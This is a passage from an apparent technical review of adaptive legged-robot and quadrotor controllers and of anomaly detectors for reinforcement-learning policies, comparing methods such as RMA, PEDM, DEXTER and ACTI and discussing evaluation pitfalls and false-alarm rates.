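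Miki and colleagues again trained a teacher and a student. The teacher received the exact ground height at 52 points around each foot, along with privileged facts such as contact forces and friction. The student received the same height readings with simulated errors, plus measurements from its joints and body. Its network combines the two sources in three steps:

*b′*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁ = RNN(*o*ₜ, *l*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

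*α*ₜ = *σ*(*g*ₐ(*b′*ₜ))

*b*ₜ = *g*_b(*b′*ₜ) + *l*ₜ ⊙ *α*ₜ

Here *o* holds the joint and body measurements, *l* is a 96-number summary of the map, and *h* is the memory of a recurrent network (RNN). The RNN combines all three into a provisional summary *b′*. A small network *g*ₐ and the function *σ* turn *b′* into the gate *α*, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each number in *l*. The symbol ⊙ multiplies *α* and *l* entry by entry. Another small network, *g*_b, adds what the robot has inferred from its movement and memory. The result *b*, called the belief state, goes to the part of the network that chooses the action.

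If one number in the map summary is 2, a gate value of 0.9 lets 1.8 through to the belief state, while a gate value of 0.05 lets through 0.1. A closed gate blocks this direct route, but the map can still influence the belief state because its summary also enters the RNN.

The student learns from two errors at once:

loss = ‖student's action − teacher's action‖² + 0.5 · ‖reconstructed conditions − true conditions‖²

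The second error comes from an extra network that estimates the true ground heights and the privileged facts from the belief state. As in RMA, the training data come from the student's own walking, so they include the consequences of its mistakes.

The student trained with three levels of map quality:

| Share of training | Simulated error | Real condition it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small errors | Normal mapping |
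| 30% | Large shifts around each foot | Errors in the robot's estimated position, or soft ground |
| 10% | Large random errors at every point | Hidden ground or failed mapping |

The researchers also raised or lowered the map readings over whole patches of ground, to imitate vegetation and deep snow.

The gate learns without labels identifying faulty maps. When a false height passes through it, the student tends to choose a worse action and reconstruct the ground less accurately, and both errors increase the loss. Training therefore favours gate values that fall when the map resembles the faulty ones or conflicts with what the robot has sensed through its feet. In this sense the gate acts as a fault detector with 96 graded outputs, each of which reduces the use of one part of the map instead of raising an alarm.

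The gate is trained only on these kinds of fault, and the designers made real faults resemble them. When the real map has a gap, the software fills it with random values, so a missing map gives the network much the same input as the large random errors in simulation.

### Misleading maps and field results

To see how the robot handled bad maps, Miki and colleagues used the extra network to read the ground height from the belief state. In one test, the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid on the map. The estimated height fell once the foot sank in and stayed low after the foot lifted off. With a transparent plastic block, the map showed flat ground, and the estimated height rose after the foot hit the block.

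The researchers then covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, corrected its estimate and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. On a slippery platform, its sliding feet disturbed the map, and the robot relied on its joint and body measurements until the map settled.

The robot did not fall in any of the field deployments. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes listed in a hiking guide. It stopped only for people to reattach a shoe and change its batteries. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, four robots covered more than 1,700 m. The controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind controller of Lee and colleagues became less reliable at 20 cm.

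The field results show that the whole system works, but they do not isolate the gate's effect. To measure that effect, the researchers trained students with and without the gate and compared how far each student's actions differed from the teacher's on ten types of simulated terrain. On average, the gate reduced the difference by 11.5% when map errors were small and by 4.5% when they were large, so most of its measured benefit came from making better use of a good map. Miki and colleagues take the two students' similar results under large errors as a sign that the gate was blocking the map. However, the student without a gate performed almost as well with a bad map, presumably because its recurrent network had also learned to discount it.

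Even with a gate, the robot can step off a cliff, because its sensors cannot detect the ground beyond the edge and the policy treats the surface as continuous. The feet cannot detect the drop until it is too late. The researchers note that the policy uses its uncertainty about the ground only implicitly, when it estimates the terrain. They suggest that measuring this uncertainty explicitly could make the robot more careful, for example by having it probe the ground with a foot.

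### Different machines that move alike

A latent that produces good walking can correspond to more than one set of physical conditions. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) studied this problem with quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*. A heavy quadrotor can move exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors.

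Upward acceleration depends on thrust divided by mass. If the same command produces 12 N of thrust in a 1 kg craft and 6 N in a 0.5 kg craft, both get 12 N per kilogram. If their resistance to turning differs in the same proportion as their turning forces, they also rotate alike. It is then impossible to distinguish the two craft by measuring their movement, however long they fly. Engineers call this non-identifiability, which means that several sets of physical values fit the same observations equally well.

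A walking robot's recent movement may also fail to show which condition the robot is in. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that a heavier load and higher friction can both show up as resistance to acceleration. Kumar and colleagues had expected such cases and saw them as a reason to estimate a latent representation of the conditions, which can safely merge those that call for the same action. But someone repairing the robot still needs to know which condition it is in.

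Non-identifiability also causes errors in a decoder that gives a single answer. The turning force from a propeller equals its thrust multiplied by its distance from the craft's centre, so a thrust of 4 N at 10 cm and a thrust of 1 N at 40 cm both give 0.4 N·m. A network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the possible answers. Here that is 2.5 N at 25 cm, which gives 0.625 N·m, a stronger turning force than either original produces.

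### Decoding a latent into many possible aircraft

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a decoder that produces a range of answers. Their quadrotor policy follows the RMA design and uses an eight-number latent estimated from recent flight. The decoder turns this latent into sets of 19 physical numbers, including mass, arm length, drag and the response time of the motors. It uses a method called conditional flow matching:

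1. The researchers simulated 20,000 quadrotors and recorded each one's physical numbers *θ*₁ and estimated latent *ẑ*.
2. For each training example, they drew a list of random numbers *θ*₀ and mixed it with the real list: *θ*_τ = (1 − *τ*)*θ*₀ + *τθ*₁, plus a little noise. The value of *τ* sets how much of the real list is in the mixture.
3. A network learned to predict the direction *θ*₁ − *θ*₀ from the mixture, *τ* and the latent.
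4. To decode a new latent, the network starts from a random list and moves it in the predicted direction in 50 small steps. Different starting lists lead to different possible quadrotors.

The researchers tested the decoder on recorded flights of a real quadrotor. They calculated the motor commands that a standard controller would send to each decoded craft and compared them with the commands the policy had sent. During a fast figure-eight, the correlation was 0.72, against 0.08 for a decoder that gave a single answer. When they attached a 100 g weight off-centre while the craft hovered, the latent shifted abruptly, and the correlations for that flight were 0.81 and 0.61.

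This is evidence that the latent contains physical information relevant to control. It is weaker evidence that the decoder can recover the true mass or arm length, because different craft can need similar commands. The training method also helped: Zhang and colleagues trained the policy and both latent encoders together, with a loss for reconstructing the physical parameters from the latent. The original RMA had no such loss, so a decoder may be able to recover less from its latent.

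The decoded craft can also serve as simulators for adjusting a robot without changing its policy. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues slowed the motors' response and used the decoded craft to retune the higher-level controller that sends commands to the policy. The retuned controller had an average position error of 0.546 m, compared with 0.705 m for a hand-tuned one, although results varied widely between flights. With normal motors, the hand-tuned controller did slightly better, at 0.198 m against 0.218 m. The decoded models predicted sideways movement well and vertical movement less well, and noisy measurements can make the models less accurate.

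The decoded craft can vary widely because many familiar craft would behave in the same way, so a wide spread does not show that the real one is unfamiliar. The method does not separately score how far a craft lies from those in training, so it is a tool for diagnosis and would need another component to detect OOD craft.

### Physical values, a latent or the history itself

Kumar and colleagues found that estimating physical values worked badly, but a newer comparison reached a different result. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, studied changes in a robot's own body: a heavier or lighter trunk, and joints that could move through only part of their normal range. They compared five policies in simulation:

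- one that received the robot's true physical values;
- one that received explicit estimates of those values;
- one that received an estimated latent for the joints, along with an estimate of the trunk's mass;
- one that took the recent history and produced actions directly, with no separate estimate;
- one that always received the values for an undamaged, unloaded robot.

The policies that used the explicit estimates or the latent performed nearly as well as the policy given the true values. The policy that used the history directly generally did worse than either when the body differed from normal. After a sudden change, the explicit estimates converged on the correct values within 0.4 seconds.

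The disagreement with RMA's result is probably because RMA's network had more to identify. RMA's simulations varied friction, load, load position and the strength of 12 motors, and some combinations may have produced nearly the same movement. Li and colleagues trained their estimator on 36 combinations of just two changes, trunk mass and joint range. These should be easier to tell apart because they affect movement in different ways.

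The result for the history-only policy is also limited because that policy used only a short window of recent movement, whereas LocoFormer, the long-memory policy for many robot bodies, can use about 18 seconds. Li and colleagues object that such long histories make training resource-intensive and adaptation slow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LocoFormer takes far more computing power to train than a policy for one robot. They add that someone has to design its range of training robots by hand, which may be difficult for other tasks.

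For trials on a real Go2, a four-legged robot of 15.7 kg, Li and colleagues chose the explicit estimates because a person can read them. They ran ten trials for each condition:

| Change to the robot | Always given normal values | Given explicit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its joint range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its joint range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
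| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The estimates helped in every condition, but the robot still failed half of its trials with a 5 kg load, even though training had covered up to 7 kg. The comparison somewhat favours adaptation, because the other policy received a wrong description of its body. A policy trained without any description might have done better. The hardware trials did not include the latent, so they do not show which form of estimate works best on a real robot.

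Explicit estimates also make an alarm easier to add, since an engineer can set a limit in kilograms or degrees, while a latent has no such units. In *FT-WBC* (2026), which concerns legged robots with arms, the leg policy receives 30 steps of history, two estimated privileged values and a 12-number estimate of faults. Because the fault estimate goes straight into the policy, the robot can change its movements without waiting for another component to respond to an alarm.

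### Conditions outside the training range

Bao and colleagues note that learned policies are typically robust only within the range of conditions covered in training. Outside that range, an RMA system's adaptation module may produce a poor latent because it was not trained on such movement, or its base policy may respond badly to a latent unlike any used in its training. The narrow-beam tests described earlier showed that even correct physical information can stop helping when loads exceed those used in training.

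RMA gives no warning in either case, because its module always outputs eight numbers with no indication of how reliable they are. GRAM, Queeney and colleagues' system for four-legged robots, adds an uncertainty estimate to this design.

Xu and colleagues object that RMA's latent can represent only differences in physical parameters chosen by an engineer. A change outside this list, or a combination of changes, may produce a misleading estimate. They also argue that RMA can give two worlds very different latents because their parameters differ, even when the robot moves in much the same way in both.

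Their alternative learns from the movements themselves. A network receives a stretch of recent movement and produces a latent that helps predict the next state. Training pulls together the latents of stretches from the same simulated world and pushes apart those from different worlds. To describe the aim, the researchers define

*L* = the largest value of (distance between average latents) / (difference between movements)

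across pairs of policies and worlds. A small *L* means that similar movements always produce similar latents. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much performance a policy can lose in a new world, and this limit falls as *L* falls. In simulated tests, their method outperformed ones based on physical parameters, including when the change was missing from the parameter list.

The proof does not guarantee good behaviour in every new world, because it assumes that the network still gives consistent latents there, and unfamiliar conditions put that in doubt. The argument that training reduces *L* also assumes that movements in different worlds overlap, but a robot that loses its footing in a completely new way may produce movements with no close match in training.

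### Learning the new dynamics from real data

Dai and colleagues, who loaded the two-legged robot with 15 kg, raise a related objection. They argue that encoders like RMA's have difficulty inferring the physical conditions during severe disturbances, so the robot reacts to problems instead of anticipating them. As described earlier, they address this by retraining the policy inside a model fitted to half an hour of real data.

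The comparison with RMA does not test the objection directly, because the RMA policy was trained on a range that included both the heavy load and the slippery floor. On a simulated slippery floor, it succeeded in 94.7% of walking segments, close to the retrained policy's 98.7%. Under the 15 kg load, it followed the commanded speed less accurately than the retrained policy and used about 50% more power. These results show that preparing one policy for a very wide range can make it perform worse, but they do not show how RMA would behave outside that range. The best evidence on that is still the A1, which carried twice its heaviest training load.

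Dai and colleagues also tested a method that estimates physical values from the recorded data and then trains a policy in a simulator with those values. The policy succeeded in 96% of segments under the heavy load but in none on the slippery floor. There, the method had estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, so the policy was trained for much more grip than the floor provided.

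A learned model of the dynamics avoids the need to name what has changed, but it has to be accurate wherever the retrained policy goes. The researchers divide its error into two parts:

error in the new world ≤ ‖*f* − *T*ₛ‖ + ‖(*f′* − *f*) − (*T* − *T*ₛ)‖

Here *T*ₛ is the average dynamics in simulation and *T* is the dynamics in the new world. The model is *f* after training in simulation and *f′* after further training on real data. The left-hand part measures how well the model learned the simulator. The right-hand part compares the model's correction with the correction needed.

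Real data from a single good policy are not enough to learn that correction, because they omit most of the ways a robot can lose its balance. In one test, a model trained on such data predicted steady walking for a policy that made the robot collapse immediately in the simulator. Dai and colleagues therefore collected their data with 20 policies from different stages of training. In a separate simulated test with a fixed amount of data, increasing the number of policies from 1 to 50 raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.42, and using 320 raised it to 0.90.

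They also discouraged the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes by reducing its reward where the model's several predictions of the next state disagreed. Without this penalty, success on the slippery floor fell from 93.6% to 77.6% in simulation. Lengthening the imagined walks from two seconds to 20, over which small errors accumulate, reduced the retrained policy's success rate from 93.6% to 12.6%.

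On a real oily floor, the retrained policy completed all five trials, while the original policy failed every one. These trials did not include RMA. The main drawback of retraining is having to collect half an hour of data. Kumar and colleagues had argued that even three to five minutes of walking might be impractical to collect, because a robot that has not yet adapted would keep falling and damage itself. Dai and colleagues limited this risk by collecting data only with policies they considered controllable, but they list safer data collection as future work. RMA adapts in under a second, and a robot may fall if adaptation takes longer.

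## Fifteen anomaly detectors compared in six simulated environments

The Rubik's cube hand and the RMA robots changed their behaviour when conditions changed, but neither system raised an alarm. Since 2021, researchers have proposed many separate detectors to do this, usually testing each one partly on disturbances they designed themselves. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a broader comparison of fifteen detectors monitoring sixty trained policies in six simulated environments. The best detectors were very good at ranking abnormal steps above normal ones, but at the thresholds tested they would still raise several false alarms a second on a walking robot.

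### Failed predictions as a sign of change

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained networks to predict how a normal run continues and treated poor predictions as evidence of a change. Their main detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), uses all the observations so far to generate samples of the next one. Five networks produce eight samples each, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual next observation. On Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum, replacing the network's memory with a short window of recent observations lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

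Danesh and Fern tested RIQN and three simpler predictors in seven simulated environments. They left out disturbances that made the agent fall or crash at once, because those were trivial to detect. The AUROC, averaged over the four predictors, ranged across environments from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics such as wind or altered gravity. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped RIQN detect a slowly drifting sensor but made it worse at detecting one that had suddenly stopped working. Roughly 10% of normal steps triggered an alarm. Danesh and Fern considered this rate too high for practical use and wrote that it needed to improve "by orders of magnitude".

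RIQN does not receive the agent's actions, so an unexpected movement may simply mean that the agent chose an unexpected action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, added the action to the input. Their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model or PEDM, scores each step as follows:

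1. Five networks, each trained on a different random resample of normal data, take the current state and action. Each outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state.
2. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
3. After the step, it compares every sample *ŝ* with the real next state *s′*, which has *n* numbers.
4. The anomaly score is the smallest error:

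score = min over the 1,000 samples of (1/*n*) ‖*ŝ* − *s′*‖²

Using the minimum allows for ordinary randomness. Suppose a normal step can leave a robot's foot anywhere from 0 to 4 cm ahead of its last position. A landing at 4 cm is 2 cm from the average prediction, but one of the thousand samples is probably very close to it, so the score is near zero. A landing at 10 cm is far from every sample, so the score is high. As Haider and colleagues put it, "one correct prediction suffices". With enough samples, one would fall close to even an abnormal outcome, but the researchers did not see this with 200 per network.

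The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated tasks, using both severe disturbances and minor ones of about 1%. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 for the severe disturbances and 0.47 to 0.58, close to guessing, for the minor ones. The researchers accept the low scores because the minor disturbances hardly affected the policy's reward.

Even a severe disturbance may do little harm. On Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2%, because the policy corrected the pole before it reached unfamiliar positions. An alarm would therefore have been correct but unnecessary. Detectors that received only states scored between 0.39 and 0.55, while PEDM scored 0.96 because the same commands now had different effects.

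### Faults that develop over several steps

One-step prediction can miss a lasting fault such as the smudged lens described earlier. To test for this, Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to a run from the beginning and later changed only its pattern. At first each noise value was independent. After the change, each value depended on the one before, for example

*y*ₜ = 0.95 · *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *ε*ₜ is a new random number. The noise had the same overall size before and after. When it affected the agent's observations, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59.

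The paper's own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It passes each variable's statistics to a separate isolation forest, which splits normal data at random values until each point stands alone. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they receive higher anomaly scores. DEXTER averages the scores across all the variables.

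DEXTER achieved the best AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. However, PEDM outperformed DEXTER on the severe disturbances from Haider and colleagues. On Cartpole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, then replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how close the newest value is to the rest:

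*k* = *c* · exp(−*d*/*σ*²)

Here *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the newest value and the others, and *c* and *σ* are settings. DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise. It trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes, but *σ* needs tuning on extra episodes.

Aljaafari and colleagues do not know why two statistics that ignore the order of events can detect correlated noise. A likely reason is that correlated values lie closer together than independent ones of the same overall size, which lowers *d* and raises *k*. If so, DEEDEE's success may depend on the particular faults used in the tests.

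### A threshold with a confidence level

These detectors produce scores but include no principled way to set the threshold. Prashant and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, using the ranking of errors on normal data. They train several networks (conditional variational autoencoders) to make the reconstructions described earlier, then collect and sort every network's reconstruction errors on normal transitions.

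With three networks, 1,000 transitions and a confidence setting of 0.95, the threshold is the 2,850th smallest of 3,000 errors. The detector raises an alarm only if all three networks' errors reach the threshold on the same step. Only 5% of the normal errors lie above it, so at most about 5% of normal steps can trigger an alarm, provided they resemble the steps used for calibration.

A threshold based only on normal data can limit false alarms but cannot guarantee a true-positive rate, although Prashant and colleagues describe this method as guaranteeing one. A fault that barely changes the dynamics also barely changes the reconstruction errors, so most of its steps will fall below any threshold chosen this way.

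The November 2026 comparison included PEDM, DEXTER and a version of DEXTER that accumulates evidence over time. It did not include RIQN, DEEDEE or the conformal detector, so there is no direct evidence of how those three compare with its winner.

### A forward model with calibration and smoothing

Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward, a detector that also predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses a single small network and then adjusts the prediction error in three ways.

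The network *f* predicts how much the state will change. The residual is the part of the real change that it failed to predict:

*e*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₊₁ − *s*ₜ) − *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The first adjustment takes account of how large residuals usually are. From normal runs, the researchers estimate the covariance *Σ*, which describes the typical size of the residuals and how they vary together. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the negative log-likelihood of the step is

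*i*ₜ = ½ *e*ₜᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *e*ₜ + constant

An error of 1 cm therefore counts much more in a variable that the network usually predicts to the millimetre than in one that it usually misses by several centimetres.

The second adjustment calibrates the score separately for each time step. Some moments are hard to predict even in normal runs, such as when a lander touches the ground. Using 20 normal episodes, the researchers calculate the mean *μ*(*t*) and standard deviation *σ*(*t*) of *i* at each time step, and then convert each new value to

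*z*ₜ = |*i*ₜ − *μ*(*t*)| / *σ*(*t*)

The absolute value also gives a high score to a step that fits the model unusually well, since a fault can move the score in either direction.

Finally, the detector averages the last 20 values:

*S*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₉) / 20

If a state variable's residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, a residual of 0.06 is three standard deviations, so *i* is ½ · 3² = 4.5, leaving out the constant. For normal bell-curve residuals, *i* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which gives *z* = (4.5 − 0.5)/0.7 ≈ 5.7. A normal *z* averages about 0.7. One such step raises the 20-step average by only 0.25, so a brief glitch has little effect, but a lasting fault that produces twenty in a row raises it by 5.

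Calibrating each time step separately requires every run to start in a similar way, so that step 300 falls at a similar point in each run. This is true of a lander that descends once per episode, but not of a robot that walks around a warehouse for hours. The robot's engineers would have to use one mean and standard deviation for all steps. In the tests, this simpler calibration lowered the AUROC by 0.009 and delayed the alarm by about 16 steps.

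### Comparing each run with a clean twin

Earlier studies usually introduced a fault partway through a run and compared the scores after it with the scores before it. This can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 1 to 3 during every run, with or without a fault. Every score after the fault is then higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0 even though the detector has not responded to the fault.

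Mittag and colleagues therefore use matched-time evaluation. Each faulty run has a twin with the same random seed but no fault. If the fault begins at step 167, they compare the two runs' scores at step 300. In the example above, the two scores are equal and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues measured how much this matters on the lunar lander. One detector, which looked for changes in how quickly similar stretches of movement diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when they compared scores within each run and 0.54 when they used clean twins. PEDM's average fell from 0.94 to 0.87 with the same change.

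They also ran the detectors on clean runs and labelled the later part "abnormal". The divergence detector separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.81, and PEDM with 0.68. When they repeated this check in the November study, eight of the fifteen detectors found a difference where none existed. The eight included PEDM and ACTI (the time-reversal detector that ACTI-Forward is based on), so calibrating each time step had not removed all of the drift.

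This affects how much weight the older results deserve. Haider and colleagues, for example, found that several density-based detectors scored well below 0.5 on minor disturbances. They traced this to the start of each episode, when the robot moves into position through states that are rare in the data. The detectors rated those normal early steps as more abnormal than the real disturbance that followed.

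DEXTER's results on Cartpole are also odd, because its AUROC was higher for minor disturbances (0.72 to 0.76) than for severe ones (0.55 to 0.71). A response to the disturbance itself should grow with severity. Drift within the episode could explain this. The clean-run check found no such drift in DEXTER, but Cartpole was not among the six environments checked.

Even with matched-time evaluation, a detector can score well by responding to the consequences of a fault. If a motor sticks, the faulty run soon differs from the matching fault-free run in position and speed as well as in dynamics. On the lander, the best detector of a stuck engine measured only how rare each state was. It responded to where the craft had ended up and could not identify the engine as the cause.

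### How the detectors ranked

The six environments were the lunar lander, Acrobot, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a simulated four-legged Ant, a simulated Humanoid and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment and fitted the detectors separately to every policy. They chose the severity of each fault before running any detector, so that they could not accidentally favour one.

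The main results cover only the four kinds of fault that met the requirements in all six environments: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the level and spread of all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table shows some of the fifteen detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% true positives | Detection delay (steps) | Scoring time per step (microseconds) |
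|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single forward model, no smoothing | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Distance from the average normal state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Divergence of similar movements | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 14.7 |

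ACTI's advantage was greatest for subtle faults. At the weakest of five severity levels, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest levels, the detectors that predict transitions differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. ACTI's lead over PEDM also varied by environment, and was 0.10 on Breakout but less than 0.01 on the Humanoid.

ACTI was about 127 times as fast as PEDM, but the difference matters little on a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Such a robot has 20,000 microseconds per decision, and PEDM takes 222. DEXTER takes 4,000 to 117,000 microseconds, depending on the environment, so it could fall behind. These times come from scoring whole recorded runs at once, so a detector that processes one step at a time on a small onboard computer would probably be slower.

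For three of the four faults, the researchers let the policy finish a normal run and then corrupted the stored observations, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings. On a real robot, corrupted readings would lead to wrong actions and then to unusual states, which might make the fault easier to detect. Only the stuck actuator affected the simulation as it ran. The AUROC of 0.958 therefore mostly measures how well ACTI recognises corrupted data, and is weaker evidence of how well it would recognise a heavier load or a slippery floor.

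### Where ACTI's advantage came from

ACTI stands for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. It adds a second network to ACTI-Forward, which tries to work backwards from the new state and the action to the old state. The detector then compares how well the step fits each model:

*i*ₜ = log *q*(forward step) − log *q*(backward step)

where *q* is the likelihood under the respective network. The idea comes from statistical physics, which compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. Some steps are hard to predict in either direction. For these, both likelihoods are low and the difference between them changes little, so Mittag and colleagues hoped that the comparison would single out steps that were truly abnormal.

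They found no evidence that the time-reversal comparison helped. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than ACTI-Forward's, a difference that could be due to chance, and its alarms came 2.2 steps later. Using only the backward model worked about as well as using both. They suggest that calibrating each time step may already have removed part of the shared difficulty that the comparison was meant to cancel. They recommend ACTI-Forward and acknowledge that without this control they would have credited the time-reversal idea with ACTI's success.

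Giving the detector the agent's actions raised AUROC by a small but consistent 0.010 and shortened the detection delay by about six steps. In an earlier pilot, which used one policy and compared scores within each run, the gain was 0.09. The benefit is probably small because the policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action is mostly predictable from the state alone.

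Smoothing made the largest difference. At the middle severity level, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps of delay. This gain of 0.040 is about as large as ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM, whose scores had neither smoothing nor calibration for each time step. Giving PEDM both would test the underlying models more fairly and might remove much of the gap. PEDM's five networks and thousand samples seem to have added little in these tests, since a single forward model without the sampling came within 0.006 of PEDM's AUROC.

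One of the fifteen detectors combined ACTI with a measure of how rare each state and action was in normal runs. It was no more accurate than ACTI alone and took almost five steps longer to raise an alarm. That result applies only to the faults tested, which did not include a shove that sends a pendulum into an unfamiliar but physically normal swing. A measure of rarity should help most in that situation.

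### Faults that remain hard to detect

Late sensor readings remain difficult to detect. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues delayed observations by up to ten steps, and ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 on both the lander and Breakout. The best detectors reached 0.73 on the lander and 0.72 on Breakout. On the lander, ACTI had to compare the readings with the agent's actions to detect the delay. The version without actions scored 0.52, close to guessing. Actions therefore helped far more with this fault than they did on average, where the gain was 0.010.

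Faults that occur only with certain actions are much harder to detect in some environments than in others. Mittag and colleagues had found in the earlier benchmark that no detector exceeded 0.64 on the lander when the dynamics changed only while the main engine fired. On Acrobot, none exceeded 0.65 for a similar fault. On Breakout, ACTI reached 0.89, though PEDM reached only 0.60.

Gradual changes also take a long time to detect, because the first abnormal steps are almost normal. When the lander's movements slowly became larger than normal, the best AUROC in the November study was 0.73. Small sudden changes can be hard to detect too. In the July benchmark, PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when every movement of the lander was 15% too large, and it reached 0.93 only when movements were more than double their normal size.

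Changing the body's mass is the closest test to a robot carrying an unexpected load. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely altered the mass of the simulated bodies, PEDM scored 0.90 on Cartpole but 0.56 on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The November study excluded tests that scaled the dynamics of HalfCheetah, the Ant and the Humanoid because the simulations became numerically unstable at high severity. The only change to the live simulation it tested on these three bodies was a stuck actuator.

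All the environments were simulated, and the faults in the main comparison began abruptly at a fixed time. Real sensors and joints wear out gradually, and several faults can occur together.

### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

ACTI has a false-positive rate of 12.8% at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps. At 50 steps a second, a healthy robot would trigger an average of 6.4 false alarms a second and spend nearly eight seconds of every minute in alarm. Because the score is an average over 20 steps, neighbouring scores are similar and the false alarms would come in clusters, which reduces the number of separate interruptions but not the total time in alarm.

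Most alarms would also be false, because faults are rare. Suppose the robot works for ten hours and has one fault that lasts ten seconds. The detector flags 475 of the fault's 500 steps, but it also flags about 230,000 of the roughly 1.8 million normal steps. Only about one flagged step in 490 would be a real detection.

An engineer cannot set this threshold in advance because it depends on the scores of abnormal steps. The study's alarms instead use the 95th percentile of normal scores, so they go off on 5% of normal steps. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, that is still 2.5 false alarms a second. ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps, or 0.22 seconds on this robot, is for the 95th-percentile threshold.

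The AUROC can be 0.958 despite these error rates because it summarises many thresholds that would flag a large share of normal steps. A robot that can tolerate one false alarm an hour needs a false-alarm rate of at most one in 180,000 steps, and performance at such low rates barely affects the AUROC. The calibration data were also too limited to establish a threshold for that rate, because Mittag and colleagues used 20 episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps for each policy, or at most 20,000 steps in total.

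A good detector also fails if its threshold is set too high, because it raises alarms late or not at all. In the July benchmark, PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors tested, at 0.874. Its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal data. On average, it raised its first alarm 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334, and it never raised one for the fault tied to the main engine. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a lower average AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps. In the November study, with a threshold at the 95th percentile and a different set of faults, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps.

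Haider and colleagues had already met this problem and compared three thresholds: the average score on normal data, the highest score, and 1.5 times the highest. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed faults and false alarms. The highest score worked best on Cartpole, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.62 for the average, but the average worked best on HalfCheetah, at 0.83 against 0.60 for the highest score. HalfCheetah's episodes were five times as long, and more normal data contain more extreme scores, which raises the highest score. The researchers acknowledge "considerable shortcomings" in their thresholds.

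Nasvytis and colleagues counted false alarms per episode, which is closer to what an operator experiences. They combined DEXTER with CUSUM, a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal average, and set the threshold so that 1% of normal episodes would raise a false alarm. In their tests with noisy observations on Cartpole, the combination detected the change in 13 to 23 steps. At exactly the 1% target rate, with episodes of 200 steps, it would raise one false alarm per 20,000 steps, or about one every seven minutes at 50 steps a second.

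Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. Stopping a robot every seven minutes would make it impractical for most work, while slowing it briefly might be tolerable. Haider and colleagues note that their detector does not determine how an agent should respond and still needs a suitable fallback, such as handing control to a person.

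## A humanoid robot with a separate monitor

The fifteen detectors in Mittag and colleagues' comparison ran only in simulation. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of the same name on a physical robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 motorised joints. RAPT runs alongside a policy trained in simulation, without changing it, and raises an alarm when the robot's movement no longer looks normal. Its thresholds can be set from normal movement either in simulation or on the real robot, so an alarm indicates a departure from whichever was used.

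### A model of normal movement

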